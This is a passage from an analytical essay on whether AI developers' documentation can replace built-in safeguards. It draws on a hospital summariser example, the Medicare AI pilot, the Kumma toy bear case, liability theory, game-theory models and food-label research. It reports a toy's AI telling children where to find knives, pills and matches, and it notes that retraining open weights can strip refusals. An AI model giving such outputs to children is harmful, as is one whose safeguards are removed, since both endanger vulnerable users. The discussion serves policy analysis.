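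The reviewers in Texas had a much easier task than the hospital's doctors would have. They looked only at requests that the software had not approved, and more than half of these deserved approval, whereas only one summary in 250 contains a dropped negation. They also had a specific question to answer and the authority to settle it. The rule on denials would not bring a reviewer any case in which the software approved an unnecessary procedure, so the Texas figures do not cover those mistakes.

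The rest of the pilot shows how much the circumstances of the review matter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages in September. According to these records, two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, under the same rule on human review as Cohere. Some of those denials may have been correct, since the pilot is meant to stop wasteful care, and the mix of requests may differ between states.

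Medicare pays the contractors for requests they deny, except those reversed on appeal, and a poor quality score reduces the payment by only 5% to 10%. The companies responsible for having a denial reviewed therefore also profit from it. Reviews were often slow, too. CMS states that contractors should answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 more pages of records in October. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, these records include letters in which CMS confronted four of its six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. CMS could do this because it had required data from the contractors and could demand corrective plans. A hospital that rents a summariser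 seldom has that much power over its supplier.

Healthcare Dive reports that EFF had already cited the Texas percentages in its lawsuit in March, taking them from a Washington Post article. They therefore cover only the first weeks of the pilot and do not come from these records.

### Switching the product off

A deployer that switches a product off needs something to fall back on. About a month before the Medicare pilot began, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS did not delay the launch, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval protected patients from wrongful denials but sacrificed the savings the pilot was meant to produce.

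If a hospital switches off its AI summariser, doctors have to read the notes themselves again, and they may have become worse at it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found these growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, the option to switch off a product becomes less useful the longer a hospital uses it.

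### A talking teddy bear

Developers can also switch a product off from their side. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that talks to children. OpenAI developed its default model, GPT-4o, and FoloToy, a company in Singapore, was the integrator. The parents were the deployers, and they could choose a different model through a web page or put the bear away.

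*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) reported that the toy bear Kumma, in its default setting, told testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home. When it ran on a Mistral model, it also explained how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. It usually avoided sexual topics or changed the subject in short conversations but discussed them in detail in longer ones, so a parent who tried it for five minutes would probably have been satisfied.

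OpenAI's usage policies already required companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to age-inappropriate content. OpenAI told PIRG that it also provides tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toy companies had to use those tools, or whether they did. The output of FoloToy's bear violated the policies even though the company had the rules and at least some means of following them.

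Other toy companies did better. Curio's toy rocket refused most of the dangerous questions, and the Miko 3 robot often told the tester to ask a grown-up. At least three of the four toys that PIRG bought appeared to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, although the exact models were unclear. This is good evidence that an integrator's own safeguards can make a large difference, and that some integrators will build weak ones. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, is more pessimistic. It found 27% of the AI-toy outputs in its tests unsuitable for children, and blamed the practice of training a model on adult content and adding child-safety layers afterwards. This result fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a fair test would need a comparable toy whose model was trained for children.

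Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy took the bear off sale, but these steps did not disconnect the bears that families already owned from every model. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI could withdraw only its own model, not Mistral's, which had given the advice on matches.

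FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review and testing. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that customers could now select GPT-5.1 and inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access, though neither company confirmed this. PIRG later retested the bear, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. The newer model, FoloToy's new filters, or both could have caused the improvement. It followed a public report and a suspension, neither of which parents could have brought about by adjusting the bear's settings.

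Developers could try to prevent such cases by checking customers before granting them access. Futurism reports that when PIRG tested the sign-up processes of five companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the intended use. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A developer that asks so little relies on its customers to read its rules and on outsiders to report violations.

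### Models that the integrator can alter

A developer that publishes its weights cannot suspend an integrator as OpenAI did, so it has to ask integrators to add protections. In its model card for Llama 3.1, for example, Meta tells them to use the model as part of a larger system with additional guardrails. An integrator can ignore this advice without Meta finding out.

Integrators can also weaken a model's built-in protections. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals that modify someone else's model. Their changes can raise risk by making the model more capable or by compromising its safety features, either deliberately or by accident while adapting it for a legitimate purpose. For example, training the summariser's model further on medical notes might improve its summaries but also make it less likely to refuse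 a harmful request. The integrator might not check for this, since refusals have little to do with summaries.

Williams and colleagues argue that an integrator may not have enough access to the original model, or know enough about it, to recognise the risks of its changes, while the developer cannot predict every change that thousands of integrators might make. They recommend voluntary guidance for both, and expect that regulators will also have to make developers reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by limiting which ones are possible. They would add duties for integrators only where integrators could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They acknowledge that developers required to reduce these risks might restrict harmless modifications too.

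Open weights also give a capable integrator a form of control that no customer of a closed model fully has. It could do the extra training on negations itself, and perhaps match or beat the developer's rate of 10 errors in 10,000, because it has medical notes and the developer may not. Good documentation of the original training would make that easier. But the work requires engineers, suitable data and tests for side effects, and a hospital that buys the finished summariser depends on the integrator having had all three.

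## Deployers' incentives and the combined effect of the conditions

A hospital that can reduce a risk may still choose not to. Checking summaries costs the hospital money, but much of the harm that checking prevents would fall on other people. At the rates estimated earlier, staff have to work about 18 hours to stop one misleading summary, which costs about $1,800 at $100 an hour. Suppose misleading summaries do $5,000 of harm on average, with most doing none and a few being disastrous. Checking is then well worth its cost to society as a whole. But if patients, their families and public insurers bear 80% of the harm, the hospital spends $1,800 to save itself $1,000, and a hospital that considered only its budget would not check.

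Hospitals consider more than their budgets, since doctors have professional duties and lawsuits are expensive. But a lawsuit corrects the incentive only if the patient finds out that a summary was wrong, and many never will.

Insurance weakens the incentive further through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the consequences. A hospital whose insurer pays its malpractice claims without raising the premium has less reason to check summaries. A developer that can pass on responsibility along with a model card likewise has less reason to build in safeguards, because it would save the cost of the extra training and pay for none of the errors. Liability law limits this because a warning usually does not substitute for a safer design.

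The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose that 200 hospitals use summarisers built on the same model, and each hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year. Checking them all would take 100,000 hours and cost $10 million a year. If the developer could prevent as many errors with $1 million of extra training, it would be the cheapest cost avoider. If the errors came from an abbreviation that only one hospital's stroke ward used, that hospital would be the cheapest cost avoider, because it could stop using the summariser on the ward's notes within minutes, while the developer would first have to learn that the abbreviation existed.

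In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff reframed the test to ask who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. This gives documentation a larger role, because a hospital cannot make the comparison without knowing the error rate. A good model card could therefore make the hospital the party best placed to prevent some errors, but it would not make the hospital's checks cheaper.

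### Deployers who want the harm

Calabresi's test works for accidents, which nobody wants, but a fraudster who uses the same model to write to patients in the style of their doctors intends the harm. The developer may know about this risk and describe it precisely to a fraudster who understands the description and has full control of the product. The fraudster will still not act to reduce the risk, so the document is no safeguard against this misuse. It could even help the fraudster, because a detailed account of the requests that get past the model's safety training also shows which requests to try.

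Developers can use safety training, filters and account suspensions without the deployer's cooperation, though determined people can bypass some of them. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. For the most dangerous abilities, withholding the weights may be the developer's only dependable option.

When an employee misuses the system, such as a clerk who searches the summaries for a neighbour's diagnosis, the hospital is still a willing deployer. It can restrict access and read the logs, and good instructions from the integrator would help. Other deployers intend no harm but profit from it, like the Medicare contractors that earned money from denials. Such a company could learn about wrongful denials from a document, but the document would not give it a reason to prevent them.

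### Rules placed on one layer

In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) questioned the assumption, common among people who want the law to govern uses of AI, that developers would keep protecting their models as before. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how parties respond to one another's choices. In their model, a developer decides how much to invest in a product's safety and performance, an integrator then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.

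Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked through the simplest case in an earlier version of the paper, with safety as the only attribute. Let x be the level of safety that the developer reaches and y the level of the finished product. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds, and the revenue equals y. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: y/2 − x²

integrator: y/2 − (y − x)²

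The table shows what each firm would do under four rules, according to these equations.

| Rule | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 for the integrator | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
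| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the integrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.49 for the integrator alone makes the product slightly less safe than no rule at all. The developer knows that the integrator must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it stops investing, which saves its whole cost and loses it very little revenue. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by almost a quarter at the lower end. A floor of 1 for the integrator alone raises safety, but the integrator only breaks even and the developer takes all the gain. Floors for both firms make the product just as safe, and each firm earns more than it would without rules because it can rely on the other to do its part.

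In the 2026 paper, which also includes performance, Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floors backfire whenever the unregulated firms would invest in both safety and performance, given costs of the same general form. When they let the firms renegotiate their shares of the revenue, only a narrow range of floors backfired and the loss of safety was modest. They present these results as possibilities, not measurements of any existing law. They also suggest that competition between developers could weaken the effect, since integrators could choose the safer model.

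Their assumption that the integrator can completely replace the developer's safety work, although at a rising cost, favours the strong claim about documentation. Even so, a weak rule on the integrator alone leaves the product less safe. The summariser's integrator may be unable to make up for missing training at any price. A strict floor would then either force the developer to do the training or leave neither firm with a product to sell.

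In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer applied the argument to software that summarises doctors' notes, and compared it to a law that made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own controls, knowing that every restaurant had to do a final inspection.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied price and quality, not safety. In their economic model, one developer sells further training and access to its AI model to two competing integrators. Each integrator decides how much data to train on, which determines the quality of its product, and then sets a price.

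- Policies that sharpen competition on price can leave customers worse off when computing and data preparation are cheap. Integrators earn less from a better product, so they do less training.
- Policies that sharpen competition on quality always benefit customers. They raise the developer's profit and lower the integrators'.
- Subsidies for the developer's computing costs reach integrators through lower training prices, but are worth the public money only when computing and data preparation are cheap.

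As in the safety model, a rule aimed at one layer changes what the other layer does. The result on quality also gives documentation some support, because Qian and colleagues treat openness about quality as a way to increase competition. If integrators had to publish comparable rates of dropped negations, they might compete to lower them. But the model depends on customers responding to differences in quality, which many hospitals cannot see. It also depends on more training always improving the product, although training can also weaken an AI model's safeguards.

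### Disclosure that changes the maker

Publishing error rates could reduce harm even if no hospital read them. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed research on the subject and found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but changes the behaviour of those who provide it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. One mechanism the review discusses is the "telltale heart effect", in which people who must disclose something tend to overestimate how closely others will look. A developer that had to publish its rate of dropped negations might therefore lower it first. Disclosure can also have the opposite effect through moral licensing, in which people who have disclosed a problem feel freer to leave it as it is.

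Food labels provide the best evidence on how makers respond. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries that tested labels on packages, menus and shelves.

| Who changed | What changed | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
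| Consumers | Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers | Vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |
| Manufacturers | Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |

The fall in trans fat is by far the largest effect, and it protected people who never looked at a label. But this finding rests on only three studies, and many of the 60 studies overall were not randomised. Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) reports no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, although few studies had measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which manufacturers can probably change more easily than natural ingredients. AI developers may likewise find it easier to reduce dropped negations, which they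 can measure and train against, than a general tendency to invent facts.

The design of the label also seems to matter. Shangguan and colleagues found no clear difference between types of label, or between voluntary and mandatory ones, but their search for studies ended in 2014. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 39 articles, including several on the mandatory warnings that Chile introduced in 2016. Manufacturers changed their recipes in response to labels with a judgement, such as a warning or a traffic light, but the two studies of labels with only numbers found no change. Mandatory labels had larger and more consistent effects. Voluntary labels with a judgement appeared on fewer than 35% of products, often the healthier ones, while those with only numbers appeared on more than 60% of products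 in the UK and Australia. Global Food Research Program (2026) likewise concludes that the best evidence supports simple, mandatory labels that interpret the numbers. Most model cards are voluntary and give test scores without interpreting them.

In Chile, many manufacturers also changed their recipes just enough to fall below the threshold for a warning. Others replaced sugar with sweeteners that the law did not cover, and children's intake of sweeteners rose, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *Front of Package Warning Labeling* (2025). If a regulator required a warning for summarisers that dropped more than 20 negations in 10,000 summaries, some developers would probably reduce these errors only enough to avoid the warning. They might also pay less attention to errors the rule did not cover, such as turning "possible fracture" into "fracture".

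For calories, consumers may respond to warning labels more than manufacturers do. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies* (Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) modelled warning labels for England, using estimates from earlier studies that the labels cut the calories people buy by 12.9% and the calories in labelled products by 3.9%. The uncertainty range for products ran from a 12.5% cut to a 5% increase, so manufacturers may not have reduced calories at all.

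Clear examples of an AI developer changing a model because it had to disclose something are hard to find. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules leave an "impact gap" between what developers disclose and any real change in what they do. Outsiders also find it very hard to check the summaries by questioning the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) cites the performance of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can influence companies. But the index scores what companies disclose, so a higher score does not mean a safer model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress.

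The closest cases in medicine, the changes to Epic's sepsis model and to the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, began with tests by outside researchers. If mandatory disclosure has a similar effect, harm will fall because the developer has improved the model. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but the improvement is itself an upstream safeguard. Governments can also require such improvements directly. *The effectiveness of mandatory v voluntary food reformulation policies*, a review of rules on the composition of food, found that mandatory rules improved diets more than voluntary ones.

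### Combining the six conditions

For each of the six conditions, take the share of a given risk for which the condition holds. If the developer knows about flaws that account for 90% of the misleading summaries, for example, the share for "known" is 0.9. If the conditions are independent, the share of the risk that documentation removes is the product

m = known × written down × delivered × understood × controllable × acted on.

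If every condition is at 90%, m is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. If every condition is at 80%, m is 26%. The extra training in the running example cuts errors from 40 to 10 in 10,000, a 75% reduction. Documentation would need about 95% on every condition to match that.

If a safeguard removes a share s of the risk and documentation removes a share m of what is left, the remaining risk is

(1 − s)(1 − m).

Documentation can replace the safeguard only if m is at least as large as s. The table applies this condition to three risks, using illustrative inputs that are mostly guesses. The 38% comes from Mamirov and colleagues' audit of what developers disclose about hallucinations. The 71% and 57% are used as a stand-in for understanding. They are the shares of American hospitals that tested all or most of their predictive tools for accuracy and bias, respectively.

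| | Bias specific to one hospital | Flaw that every product inherits | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Written down | 50% | 38% | 90% |
| Delivered | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Understood | 57% | 71% | 100% |
| Controllable | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Acted on | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| **Removed by documentation (m)** | **3%** | **11%** | **0%** |
| **Removed by the safeguard (s)** | **10%** | **75%** | **60%** |
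| Risk left with documentation only | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Risk left with the safeguard only | 90% | 25% | 40% |
| Risk left with both | 87% | 22% | 40% |

The bias could arise because a clinic records interpreted conversations in a format that no other hospital uses, which leads the summariser to make more mistakes about patients who do not speak the local language. Neither measure helps much, because the developer is barely aware of the format. If the hospital runs its own test for the bias, it removes more of the risk (0.57 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 41%), because it no longer depends on what the developer knows, writes down and delivers. Documentation explaining how to run such a test could increase that share.

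The inherited flaw is the dropped negation. Documentation alone reduces the errors from 40 to about 36 in 10,000, the safeguard alone reduces them to 10, and both together reduce them to about 9. If developers wrote down every flaw they knew about, documentation would remove 29% of the risk, far less than the safeguard does. Adding documentation could also leave patients worse off than the original safeguard alone. This would happen if the developer put less effort into its safeguard because customers now had a warning, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, and the safeguard removed less than 72% of the errors instead of 75%.

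For deliberate misuse, better documents change nothing, because one of the six shares is zero.

### Whether the conditions are independent

Multiplying the six shares is too pessimistic if the same deployers do well on every condition. Hospitals in the American survey do seem to differ in this way, since members of a large system test their tools far more often than independent hospitals do. Suppose that half of all hospitals achieve 95% on each of the last three conditions and the other half 65%, so that the average is 80%. The average product of these three shares is then

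(0.95³ + 0.65³) / 2 ≈ 57%,

compared with 0.8³ ≈ 51% if every hospital were average. With 80% on the first three conditions, m rises from 26% to 29%. Documentation therefore works slightly better than the simple formula suggests, but the benefit is unequal. It removes about 44% of the risk in the better hospitals and 14% in the others. Extra training of the model protects patients in both.

Clustering cannot raise m, the share of risk that documentation removes, above the limit set by the weakest condition. If developers document only 38% of the risk from a flaw, m cannot exceed 38%, however good the hospitals are.

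Safeguards and documentation can also affect each other. After the extra training, only one summary in 1,000 contains a dropped negation, and reviewers are worse at noticing rare errors. The warning might then remove a smaller share of the remaining risk than it would have of the original risk, in which case the formula would overstate the benefit of having both.

When an upstream safeguard fails, it fails for everyone at once, which an average rate does not show. If an update undid the extra training, all 200 hospitals would be exposed on the same day, and misleading summaries would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Checks by separate hospitals are much less likely to fail together, and they can also reveal that the safeguard has failed. If each hospital had only a 5% independent chance of noticing and reporting the change within a month, the chance that at least one would do so would be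 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. This is a strong reason to keep downstream checks even when the developer's safeguard is much better than any of them.

The developer's documents are a weaker backup than local tests and human review, because every customer gets the same documents. If the model card doesn't mention that the model drops negations, none of the 200 hospitals will learn about the fault from it. Local tests and human review can catch a fault that the developer has missed, but hospitals would lose some of that protection if they all used the same integrator's review screen or the same AI tool to decide which summaries to check.
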